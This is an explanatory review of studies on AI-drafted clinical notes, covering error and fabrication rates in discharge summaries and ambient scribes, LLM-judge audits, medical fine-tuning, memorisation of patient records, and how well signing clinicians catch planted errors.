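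In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 senior physicians assessed pairs of summaries, one by a model and one by a physician, for 100 UCSF hospital stays of three to six days. They rated overall quality about the same, at 3.67 out of 5 for the model and 3.77 for the physicians. The model's summaries were more concise and coherent but less comprehensive, and they contained more errors, averaging 2.91 per summary compared with 1.82 for the physicians'. Individual errors were about equally harmful in potential, but because the model made more of them, its summaries had a higher overall score for potential harm. On a scale from 0 to 7, they scored 0.84 and the physicians' scored 0.36.

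*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o at a hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands. GPT-4o is the successor to GPT-4, which, according to the paper, was the model in the UCSF discharge study. It ran inside Epic's record system with Epic's own undisclosed prompt, and the paper mentions no fine-tuning. Eight clinicians, two to a pair, rated 292 pairs of summaries from 16 departments, each pair with one summary by a physician and one by GPT-4o. The total scores were the same, though the model's summaries were less complete and more concise. Both raters said they would trust 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the model's. Both rejected nine of the model's summaries and none of the physicians'.

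The Dutch raters reported no fabrications, but this is weak evidence that there were none. They didn't have the patients' full records, so they couldn't have told a plausible fabrication from a fact. They also had no separate score for fabrication. Omissions are somewhat easier to notice without the record, for instance when a summary never says what treatment the patient received. Twenty of the model's summaries scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness, and half of those left out the course of the patient's illness in hospital.

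In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026), 21 emergency physicians compared one-sentence patient summaries written by GPT-4o with those written by the treating doctors for 99 visits. They preferred the model's sentence in 50 cases and the doctor's in 38. Emergency doctors often open a note with such a sentence, which says who the patient is, their relevant history and why they have come. The researchers had off-the-shelf GPT-4o choose which of a patient's earlier hospital notes to read, then write the sentence. The prompt included three sentences that doctors had written for similar patients.

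The design favoured the model. The reviewers judged both sentences against the earlier notes, which were the model's only source apart from basic details and the patient's complaint. The treating doctor had also talked to the patient and examined them, and anything learned that way could look unsupported to the reviewers. Golchini and colleagues excluded 12 cases in which the doctor's sentence gave a different complaint from the one in the model's input, but they still describe the model's measured advantage as a likely upper bound. Only one physician reviewed each case.

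**Veterans Health Administration scribes.** Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested 11 ambient scribes on recordings of five simulated primary care visits. NEJM Clinician reports that the vendors are undisclosed, that three clinicians also wrote a note from each recording, and that six raters scored every note. Two visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks. HealthDay reports that the clinicians' notes scored higher on all five visits. UW Medicine (2026) says that the scribes did especially badly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness.

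| Comparison | AI system | Measure | AI | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* | GPT-4 | Errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Mehri and colleagues | GPT-4o with Epic's prompt | Summaries that both raters trusted | 85.3% | 95.5% |
| Golchini and colleagues | GPT-4o with examples in the prompt | Accuracy, out of 5 | 4.18 | 3.40 |
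| Reddy and colleagues, via HealthDay | 11 scribes, vendors undisclosed | Quality on the visit with the largest gap, out of 50 | 20.3 | 43.8 |

The scoring instrument that Reddy and colleagues used has a poor record for consistency. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study of emergency department notes in which two ratings of the same note had almost no correlation (0.07, where 1 is perfect). Having six raters for each note helps, and a gap of more than 20 points is hard to explain by inconsistent rating. But the scores measure a note's overall quality, not how many errors it contains.

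*Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe*, by contrast, reports that AI-generated notes did better than handwritten ones, although nobody had corrected the transcripts or edited the AI-generated notes. Researchers at Groote Schuur Hospital in South Africa compared a scribe based on a large language model with handwritten notes from 49 real consultations.

The clinicians wrote their notes under different conditions, which probably explains part of this disagreement. In the Veterans study, clinicians worked from the same recordings as the scribes, so they could concentrate on writing a good note. The South African notes were handwritten at the time of the consultation. A hospital that wants to know whether a scribe will improve its records should compare the scribe's notes with those its staff write on an ordinary day, rather than with their best possible notes.

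### An audit of three scribes in 2026

Fox and colleagues had three commercial scribes write up the same 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were recorded British primary care consultations with actors as patients, from the collection that Asgari and colleagues also used, and 45 were simulated American outpatient visits. The team wrote the other 40 and, in 30 of them, planted details that scribes tend to get wrong. One product generated two versions of nearly every note, using different templates, which brought the total number of notes to 565.

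The team then searched for errors in two stages, using general-purpose models as LLM judges:

1. Claude Opus 5 read every note 12 times. In 11 of the readings it looked for one known type of error, and in the other it looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep.
2. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 separately compared each of the 5,898 with the full note and transcript. The prompt told them to reject any proposed error that they could defensibly reject. GPT-5.4 decided the cases on which they disagreed. In the end, 618 remained.

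Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%) contained at least one of those 618 errors. The 618 include duplicates because different readings often turned up the same mistake, and the team estimates that about 265 were distinct. On a written clinical scale, 476 of the 617 graded errors could plausibly have changed a patient's care or safety, which is close to the definition of a major error.

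Excluding invented names, sexes and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%. Access to a patient record might have prevented many of these errors, but it wouldn't prevent them all and could introduce others, so this figure is only a rough guide to how a scribe connected to a hospital's records would perform.

The rate also depends heavily on which consultations a study uses. It was 43.4% on the British recordings, 28.3% on the American ones and between 13% and 19% on the consultations that the team wrote, so a different mix would have changed the overall rate for the same products.

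The three products had rates of 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3%, but Fox and colleagues warn against using these rates to rank the products. Only the product with the lowest rate received transcripts instead of audio. It also supplied half of the notes, which lowered the overall rate.

Two clinicians checked small samples of the judges' work without knowing which proposed errors the judges had accepted. One of the study's authors, a physician, agreed with 20 of 21 accepted errors. A clinician with no other involvement in the study agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. These results suggest that most of the 618 accepted errors are real, but the samples covered only 33 of them. The clinicians also saw 13 proposed errors that the judges had rejected, and considered all 13 genuine. They disagreed with only one of the 46 proposed errors they saw, so they may have been inclined to agree with any error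 they were shown.

The audit could have missed errors, because nobody measured how many Claude Opus 5 failed to propose or checked the 7,780 it proposed and then discarded as unimportant. The audit included no clinician-written notes, so it can't show whether the scribes did better or worse than doctors would have. The authors work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, but they used none of its products to produce the results and have published their prompts and the 618 errors.

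### One set of notes, four error rates

Fox and colleagues also measured how much their own strictness affected the result. They had Claude Opus 5 re-review 115 of the notes, which contained 1,295 proposed errors, under a more lenient instruction. The model was told to keep any proposed error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if minor or arguable. The model, its settings, the notes and the transcripts stayed the same. The team had also saved each judge's separate verdicts from the main audit, so they could compare four ways of reviewing the same material.

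| Reviewer | Instruction | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 deciding splits | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The instruction had by far the largest effect on the proposed errors. The choice of model mattered too, since GPT-5.5 alone found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 alone. Combining the judges barely changed the overall rate.

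The lenient review upheld all 134 errors that the combined judges had upheld, plus 889 others. The strict and lenient reviews therefore agreed on the most clear-cut errors but used different thresholds, and neither threshold gives the true error rate. A hospital needs a fairly strict standard to estimate how often a note could harm someone, but the lenient figure may be closer to how much editing its doctors will have to do.

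The clinicians may also have applied a standard closer to the lenient one, since they accepted all 13 of the errors they saw that the judges had rejected. But 13 is a very small sample, and the judges had rated all of these errors as highly important before rejecting them.

### The same effect in vendors' studies

Two vendor research teams have found similar effects in their own products. Fox and colleagues describe a preprint by Bergman and colleagues (2026), *Quality, consistency, and clinical safety of AI-generated versus clinician-written clinical notes*, which covers 385 consultations in five countries. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI-written notes, while clinicians working without its help found them in 6.2%. Bergman and colleagues all worked for the company whose product they tested.

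It isn't clear which figure is closer to the truth. The clinicians may have missed errors, or the automated reviewer may have flagged things that didn't matter. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with the audit by Fox and colleagues, in which clinicians accepted more errors than the strict judges did. Those clinicians were judging errors that someone had already pointed out, which is much easier than finding them unaided, as Bergman's clinicians had to.

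When Vachhani and colleagues (2026) stopped counting clinically reasonable inferences as fabrications, the share of flagged notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1%. For example, if a patient mentions taking insulin and the note lists diabetes, but nobody said "diabetes", a strict reviewer would call the diagnosis a fabrication and a lenient one would accept it. Most doctors would probably accept it too, but the same leniency could let through a wrong guess about why a patient takes a drug with several uses.

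Having doctors decide doesn't fully solve the problem, because they disagree. In another study by Bergman and colleagues (2026), ten clinicians judged whether reported documentation errors were genuine. Their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Why omission rates vary so much

The audits differ most in the share of errors that were omissions. In the two products that Biro and colleagues tested, the share was 54% and 83%. Fox and colleagues found 23% in their own audit, but they cite two other studies that found 76% for five commercial scribes and 86% for ChatGPT-4 prompted with transcripts.

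The products may differ, but strict review also rejects a larger share of proposed omissions than of proposed fabrications. A reviewer can check whether a drug appears in the transcript, but whether a note should have mentioned the patient's job is a matter of opinion, so a judge told to reject anything debatable will usually reject that proposed omission. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, the judges upheld 24.6% of proposed fabrications from the targeted search but only 6.1% of proposed omissions.

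They also rejected some omissions because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, which was the reason for 10 of the 40 rejected omissions that the team examined. Other auditors count a fact as missing if it isn't in the section where it belongs. An allergy that appears only in the last paragraph of the plan would count as an omission only under the second rule, although a hurried doctor might overlook it either way.

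Results are closer when studies use the same unit, such as the share of notes with an omission. Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes, which they compare with 18% in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot of a scribe in real clinics during July and August 2024. The 31 physicians in that pilot checked 356 of the 7,545 notes they had drafted with the scribe. The similarity is encouraging but could be a coincidence, because the pilot relied on doctors checking their own notes, while Fox and colleagues relied on language models given a strict instruction.

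Random variation between a model's outputs probably explains less of the disagreement. *Are LLMs reliable?* (2025) tested 12 models from Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI by giving each the same note-writing prompt several times. The wording changed between attempts, but the meaning stayed largely consistent. This doesn't show that the notes were right, because a model can repeat the same mistake. LLM judges may also vary between runs, and Fox and colleagues ran theirs only once.

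### What to ask about a quoted error rate

An error rate is hard to interpret without answers to a few questions, which a buyer can put to a supplier:

- **What is it a percentage of?** It could be sentences, notes or all the errors found. To convert a sentence rate, the buyer also needs the average length of a note and some idea of how the errors cluster.
- **What counted as an error, and who decided?** Fox and colleagues give the example of a vendor that advertised capturing 90.2% of the relevant information. The figure treated missing information as a defect only if it was major or critical. A buyer should ask for the reviewers' instructions and, if the reviewer was an LLM judge, the model's name and version.
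- **What did the reviewers compare the note with?** A reviewer with the full record or recording can find fabrications that are invisible in the finished text. Even then, an error already in the record may go unnoticed.
- **Which system and which patients?** The answer should include the task, the model version, the prompt or template, the language and specialty, and whether the recordings came from real consultations. None of the three scribes in the 2026 audit gave the researchers a version number, so nobody can be sure whether a hospital buying one today would get the same software.
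- **Were the notes drafts or signed versions?** Most of these studies measured drafts that no clinician had corrected. The rate in the patient's record depends on how many of the errors the signing clinician catches.
- **How did clinicians' notes do under the same rules?** In a vendor's evaluation that Fox and colleagues cite, reviewers reported fabrications in 31% of AI-written notes, which sounds alarming until one learns that they also reported them in 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits.

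## Does training a model on medical text make it safer?

Fine-tuning can make a model's notes read more like a hospital's own. There is much less evidence that it makes them more faithful to the patient's chart, and badly chosen training data can make them less faithful. Many medically tuned models were built on small general-purpose models that are now old, and newer models without medical tuning often outperform them.

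### What the training text can change

Training a model on medical literature, such as research papers and clinical guidelines, mostly adds vocabulary and knowledge. BioMistral-7B, for example, is a general-purpose model that its developers trained further on papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. Such training might help a model link a blood-pressure tablet to kidney damage, but it gives the model no practice at working out from 40 pages of notes whether a particular patient still takes the tablet.

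Training on clinical notes also exposes a model to their shorthand and layout. An obstetrician might write "G6P4013" to record that a woman has been pregnant six times and how those pregnancies ended, and a model trained on thousands of such notes is more likely to interpret the code correctly. Researchers often use notes from MIMIC, a public database of patients at one Boston hospital. MIMIC-III covers critical care between 2001 and 2012, so a model described as "trained on real clinical notes" may have been trained only on intensive-care notes that are well over a decade old.

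A hospital's own notes also follow local habits in their headings, their length and the details doctors choose to include. One department might head a section "Assessment and Plan" and another "A/P" or "Impression and Plan".

None of this training makes the model check its draft against the chart.

### How training can teach fabrication

Each fine-tuning example pairs an input with a target output, and training makes the model more likely to produce that output. When the target contains facts that the input doesn't, the model learns to supply details it has no basis for.

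Clinical records contain many such pairs, since doctors also write down what they learned at the bedside or from a colleague. Rodrigues and Lopes (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries*, matched MIMIC-III discharge summaries with the other notes from the same hospital stays. In their training data, the summaries averaged 1,803 words and the matching notes averaged 1,553 in total, so some of the summaries' content probably came from outside those notes.

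In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of training on such material. Most of the team had ties to the scribe company Abridge. They first examined 30,000 encounters in which clinicians had edited drafts from a commercial scribe, whose underlying model is undisclosed. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition that the model's input didn't support, though the additions may have been correct.

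Three small open models drafted discharge summaries from MIMIC-III notes. Real edits are confidential, so the team had GPT-5.5 simulate edits to these drafts, adding facts from the summaries doctors had written. The team then fine-tuned each model on the edited versions of its drafts and compared it with the untuned original. Few other studies make this comparison, which separates the effect of tuning from the effect of using a different model.

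The tuned models' summaries included more of the clinical terms that doctors had used but were less faithful to the notes. On a scale from 1 to 5, accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 for Qwen-2.5-7B, from 2.92 to 1.95 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.32 to 2.14 for Gemma-3-4B.

Most of the damage disappeared when GPT-5.5 removed the unsupported edits before training. Nurse practitioners then compared summaries for ten hospital stays. In eight, they judged the untuned model's summary more faithful to the notes than the one from the model tuned on unfiltered edits. The model tuned on filtered edits did better than the untuned one in three stays and about as well in six. Ten stays are too few for a precise estimate, but the results suggest that tuning on filtered edits improved coverage without reducing fabrication much.

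Many studies score a model by how closely its summaries resemble a doctor's. In this experiment, the resemblance grew while the summaries became less accurate, so a supplier that advertises a gain in this score may be selling a model that fabricates more.

### A Swiss hospital's discharge notes

Some of the best evidence for tuning on local notes comes from Burn, Zwick and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*. They fine-tuned an open model, Mixtral 8x7B, on German-language records from the Cantonal Hospital Aarau in Switzerland, making a separate version for each of three kinds of hospital stay: planned chemotherapy, acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and related emergencies) and acute low back pain. They trained each version on 1,028 to 1,920 past cases.

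Nine physicians scored 150 notes about 30 stays without knowing which system had written them.

| Model | How the team adapted it | Median score (9 to 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | Fine-tuning | 33 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Four examples in the prompt | 32 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, a larger model | Four examples in the prompt | 30 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Instructions only | 28 |

Llama 3.1 70B, which was also larger and given four examples, scored about the same as the other untuned models. Fine-tuning therefore helped more than using a bigger model, which matters to a hospital that can only run a small one. But with four well-chosen examples, the untuned Mixtral 8x7B scored within a point of the tuned version.

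The tuned model's lead was clearest in style and structure. It also did better than the untuned Mixtral models on the score's one item on fabrication, but nobody counted the fabrications or omissions. The physicians agreed poorly with one another (0.33, where 1 is perfect), so a one-point difference in the median means little.

Four other doctors then tried to tell the tuned model's notes from human ones and were right 51.7% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. The model imitated the style of human notes well, but this could also make its errors harder to spot, because an invented follow-up appointment in the hospital's usual phrasing would not stand out.

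### Familiar and unfamiliar records

A tuned model may lose its advantage on records unlike those it trained on. Karacan, Di Eugenio and Thornton (2026) tested this in *Bridging the Domain Divide* on a narrow task, assigning each line of a note to a section such as "allergies" or "social history". They trained several small language models, which can sort text but can't write it, on labelled MIMIC-III notes. They then compared these with off-the-shelf general-purpose models, first on more MIMIC-III notes and then on 100 obstetric notes.

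In *EHR-R1*, Liao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a much larger model on MIMIC-IV, a newer release of records from the same Boston hospital. Its largest version started from Qwen2.5-72B, an open general-purpose model. EHR-R1 predicts things such as the next diagnosis, the next test or the risk of death, and it doesn't write notes either.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. A perfect score is 1.

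| Test | Best tuned model | Best off-the-shelf model |
|---|---|---|
| Section labels, MIMIC-III notes | 0.79 | 0.64 (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Section labels, obstetric notes | 0.66 | 0.86 (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Next step in care, MIMIC-IV records | 0.67 (EHR-R1) | 0.35 (Qwen2.5-72B) |
| Main diagnosis, MIMIC-IV records prepared differently | 0.89 (EHR-R1) | 0.88 (DeepSeek-R1) |

In both studies, the tuned models had a large lead on material that closely matched their training, but in the section-labelling study they fell behind on the obstetric notes. Llama improved on those notes partly because the test was easier, with 28 possible labels instead of 51. The easier test doesn't explain why the tuned models did worse, especially as Karacan and colleagues had excluded the obstetric headings that those models had never seen.

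The off-the-shelf models sometimes made a different mistake, inventing headings that weren't on the list. Mistral 7B did this for 22% of lines in the MIMIC-III notes and Llama 3.3 70B for 3.5%. A model that can only pick from a fixed list can't make this mistake, so restricting the output may be an easier safeguard than medical training for tasks like coding or labelling.

EHR-R1 kept its advantage on some tasks outside its original test. It assigned detailed diagnosis codes better than DeepSeek-R1 (0.35 compared with 0.26), and on records from Stanford it predicted events such as readmission better than general and medical models of similar size. Broader medical training helped less. Google's medical model, MedGemma-27B, scored 0.32 on the next-step tasks, the same as GPT-4o and slightly below the off-the-shelf Qwen2.5-72B. EHR-R1's gains seem to come from training on this kind of record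 and task, which is a reason to doubt that they would extend to writing a discharge letter.

### Fabrication rates in medical and general models

Most direct comparisons of fabrication rates use medical questions instead of patient records, and their results conflict. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 45% to 57% for three medically tuned models, BioMistral-7B, Meditron-7B and PMC-LLaMA-7B, and 21% for Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning. But the tuned models were built on general-purpose models released in 2023, a year before Llama 3.1. The comparison therefore shows that a newer general-purpose model can hallucinate less than older medical ones, but it doesn't show that medical training made those models worse.

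*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) compared medical and general models on 131 prompts. The medical models, MedGemma and HuatuoGPT, hallucinated on 64% of the prompts and the general models on 67%, a difference of about four prompts. Both rates are high because the researchers chose prompts that had always made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hallucinate.

*MedHallu* (2025) cites three papers from 2023 and 2024 as evidence that fine-tuned models fabricate less than general ones. But Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, found that then-new general models, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, typically resisted hallucination well from the start, while older models, including medical ones, often did poorly. Both findings can be true if fine-tuning improves a given model, but by less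 than switching to the next generation of general models does.

In a test closer to clinical documentation, *Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) asked five small models 962 questions about patients' discharge summaries. BioMistral-7B, the only medically tuned model, answered 48.1% correctly, while the four general models scored between 76.9% and 96.3%. BioMistral scored 63.8% in an earlier run of the same study, which would still have put it last.

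The researchers then had each model look for an error in its own answer and, if it found one, write a new answer using a worked example. This raised the accuracy of a small DeepSeek model by 9 percentage points. BioMistral gained 2.3 points, which could be chance. The model often failed to identify its own mistakes and instead produced unrelated biomedical facts, probably left over from its medical training. If so, the training had made it worse at following instructions, a serious drawback for a hospital that relies on prompts to control the output.

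BioMistral's input limit may also explain the result. The model could take in only about 4,000 tokens, so a long discharge summary left little room for the instructions and the example. The study didn't include the untuned Mistral model from which BioMistral was built, so it can't separate the effect of medical training from the limits of an old model.

### Tuned models and today's frontier models

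None of these comparisons includes a frontier model from 2026. Their strongest off-the-shelf models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are well behind current models, and most of their tuned models are small. It is still unknown whether tuning a current frontier model on a hospital's notes would reduce fabrication.

An older comparison suggests that a stronger general model can make up for a lack of tuning. Rodrigues and Lopes fine-tuned Mistral-7B on more than 20,000 hospital stays and compared it with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which they did not fine-tune but gave one example in the prompt. Gemini's summaries were closer to the doctors' own, while the open models often fabricated or repeated information even after tuning. But Gemini had an unfair advantage, because its prompt listed the headings to use and Mistral's contained only a short instruction.

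Supporters of tuning can point out that a general model hasn't been trained on a hospital's conventions, and that a few examples can't cover every specialty. Tuning can also make a small model good enough to run on the hospital's own computers. The Swiss team needed only two graphics cards, and the records never left the hospital.

The case is stronger still for languages scarce in general training data. Ali, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Oriented Multilingual Orthopedic Diagnosis*, sorted orthopaedic notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six diagnostic categories. Their specialised models were more reliable than off-the-shelf language models, particularly in Hindi and Punjabi. But the off-the-shelf models had no examples in their prompts, and sorting notes is much easier than writing them.

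The argument for a strong general model is that a good prompt can provide most of the benefit of fine-tuning. At the Swiss hospital, prompting with four examples worked nearly as well as fine-tuning, and Asgari and colleagues sharply reduced major errors by changing only the prompt. A hospital can also reuse its prompt and examples when a better model comes out, although it has to test the new combination.

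For drafting notes in a widely used language, the evidence favours starting with a strong general model and a carefully tested prompt. Tuning makes more sense when the task is narrow and repetitive, when general models handle the language badly, or when records must stay on modest local hardware.

### Why "fine-tuned" doesn't mean "validated"

"Fine-tuned" describes how a supplier made its model, so the model still needs the same local validation as an untuned one. Developers who tune a model specifically to reduce fabrication may not rely on tuning alone. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on discharge summaries from MIMIC-III and then built a separate program to check the model's statements against the record.

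A model tuned on patient records may also memorise them, a risk that a hospital avoids by leaving the weights unchanged. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. After tuning, the model's first suggestion was right for 54.8% of test patients, up from 48.6%.

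But across 10,000 outputs, the tuned model also reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information from its training records, including 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Protected health information can be tied to a person and is covered by the US privacy law HIPAA.

Li and colleagues deliberately left identifying details in the records to measure the leak. Removing those details automatically would reduce the leak but probably not eliminate it. When the team read 200 of the outputs that overlapped with the original records, they found 30 identifiers that their detection software had missed. They also found 98 other sensitive details, such as a history of substance use or a death in the family.

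Shorter training might not solve the problem either. When the team tuned a medical version of Llama 3 on the same records, memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, but diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. A hospital that buys a model tuned on patient records should therefore ask whose records they were, how the supplier removed identifying details and whether anyone has tried to extract the text from the model.

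A supplier that moves to a newer base model also has to repeat the fine-tuning, because the weight changes fit only the model they were made for, and the old test results no longer apply. The Swiss hospital would have to do this three times, once for each kind of stay. Rodrigues and Lopes needed almost four days on a single graphics card to tune one small model. The computing probably costs less than the labour of selecting the training notes, removing unsupported content and checking the new model's output.

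## Can the clinician who signs the note catch the mistakes?

Whether or not a hospital fine-tunes its model, its final safeguard is usually a clinician who reads, corrects and signs every draft. This review removes many errors, but in two experiments doctors missed more than half of the planted errors on average, so a signature is weak evidence that a note is accurate.

### The case for clinician review

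The argument for review is strongest when the doctor who signs the note also attended the visit. That doctor heard the patient and made the decisions, so they can compare the draft with what they remember. They are also responsible for the note, which gives them a reason to read it carefully.

Several Canadian doctors made this argument in 2026, after Ontario's auditor general criticised how the province had approved 20 AI scribes. In tests on simulated consultations, nine of the 20 invented information, 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed and 17 missed important mental health details, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026). The tests dated from 2024 or earlier. Will Falk, a consultant who has written about AI in Canadian healthcare, replied that newer systems are better and that "every serious deployment assumes clinician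 review". Paul Forman, an Ontario family doctor, strongly supported the tools but said physicians must scrutinise the output and remain responsible for it.

In *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026), Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton, compares AI scribes to dictation software, whose output doctors already have to check. In the same article, Bolu Ogunyemi, president of the Canadian Medical Association, compares them to a medical student who writes the notes. The student comparison is imperfect because a supervisor can ask a student why they wrote something.

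Doctors do catch real mistakes. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician in Ontario, told Glauser that his scribe had recorded a patient who had two alcoholic drinks a week as not drinking at all, and that he corrected it immediately. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 713 edits to 200 notes drafted by two commercial scribes, whose underlying models are undisclosed. Of these, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or orders for them, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medication and 25.9% diagnoses. In one example, the clinician replaced an unusable dose of an epilepsy drug, "one pump", with 500 mg. Only 7.2% of edits swapped everyday words for medical ones or the reverse. Some edits added detail instead of fixing an error. The researchers also sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so the study can't show how many errors clinicians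 left in.

Scribes also have benefits unrelated to accuracy. HealthDay's *AI Scribe Use Modestly Reduces Clinical Documentation Time* (2026) covers a study of 8,581 clinicians in which those who adopted a commercial scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation. Glauser reports this reduction per eight hours of patient care. She also cites a study in which burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* explains that the participants in that study volunteered and rated their own burnout.

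Patients may also feel better listened to when clinicians use an AI scribe. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, studied 14 US emergency departments that used Abridge, a scribe built on its maker's own models, which were adapted for clinical use. When clinicians used it, 82.0% of surveyed patients gave them the top rating for listening, compared with 76.6% when they didn't. Clinicians chose when to use the scribe, so they may have picked visits that were already going well.

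### Experiments with planted errors

A direct way to test how well clinicians catch mistakes is to give them documents with known errors and count how many they find. Biro and colleagues, who also ran one of the scribe audits described earlier, did this in a 2025 simulation in which 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' portal messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor fixed all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

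The four errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes, were:

- a misspelt drug name;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a reply that didn't recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only five noticed the ketoacidosis. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. So for each error, at least a fifth of the doctors edited the draft but left the mistake in, which shows that an edit does not prove the doctor caught the error. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

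Neither account names the model that wrote the drafts. With so few doctors and so few faulty drafts, the exact percentages could easily be different in another hospital. The patients were also fictitious, so the doctors couldn't draw on what they knew about them, and a missed error would harm no one.

A 2026 experiment by Peter May and colleagues tested whether specialists could find errors inserted into synthetic cancer records, such as a wrong chemotherapy regimen or a laboratory value that conflicted with the rest of the record. In complex discharge summaries, oncology specialists found 47.8% of the errors on average, according to Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8% and o4-mini-high found 87.8%, while Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model run locally, found 35.6%. The article mentions no fine-tuning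 of these models.

These detection rates don't include false alarms, which a hospital would have to count before using a model as a checker. The more important result for human review is that specialists missed about half of the errors in their own field, so a lack of medical knowledge probably doesn't explain most of those misses.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Aviation researchers described it first, and it also affects experienced doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions from a simulated AI system that they believed was real. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

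When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced radiologists were less biased by it, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Rating an image is a different task from checking a note, so these percentages may not apply to AI-drafted text.

A similar problem has affected real patients. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article, cites a study of automated readings of heart tracings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

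People also tend to check less carefully when most drafts are good. Biro and colleagues suggest this as one reason the doctors in their study missed errors, since 14 of the 18 drafts had none. Someone who has read 50 correct notes in a row has little reason to expect a mistake in the next. The errors that a more accurate model still makes could therefore be harder to catch.

Fabrications are especially easy to overlook when they sound typical. A model may invent details that a doctor expects, such as clear lungs in a patient with a mild cough. The invented sentence contains no spelling mistake or odd phrase that would make the doctor check it. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent text increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

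An omission leaves no wrong sentence to notice, so the reader has to think of what should be there. *For the record* warns that this may make omissions particularly difficult to identify. But according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment caught omissions about as often as factual errors. That experiment included only four faulty drafts, too few to settle whether omissions are harder for people to find.

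Repetition within a note can also hide an omission. Fox and colleagues mapped 1,791 facts in a set of corrected notes and found that 32% appeared in more than one place. If a finding is missing from the examination section but still appears in the doctor's conclusion, the note seems complete.

### Checking a visit and checking a chart

A doctor who has just seen the patient has a good chance of noticing a wrong drug in the note. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the physicians checked drafts from their own visits, typically about four hours afterwards, and had agreed to look for particular kinds of error. A doctor who finishes 20 notes late in the evening remembers each visit less clearly and may confuse one patient with another.

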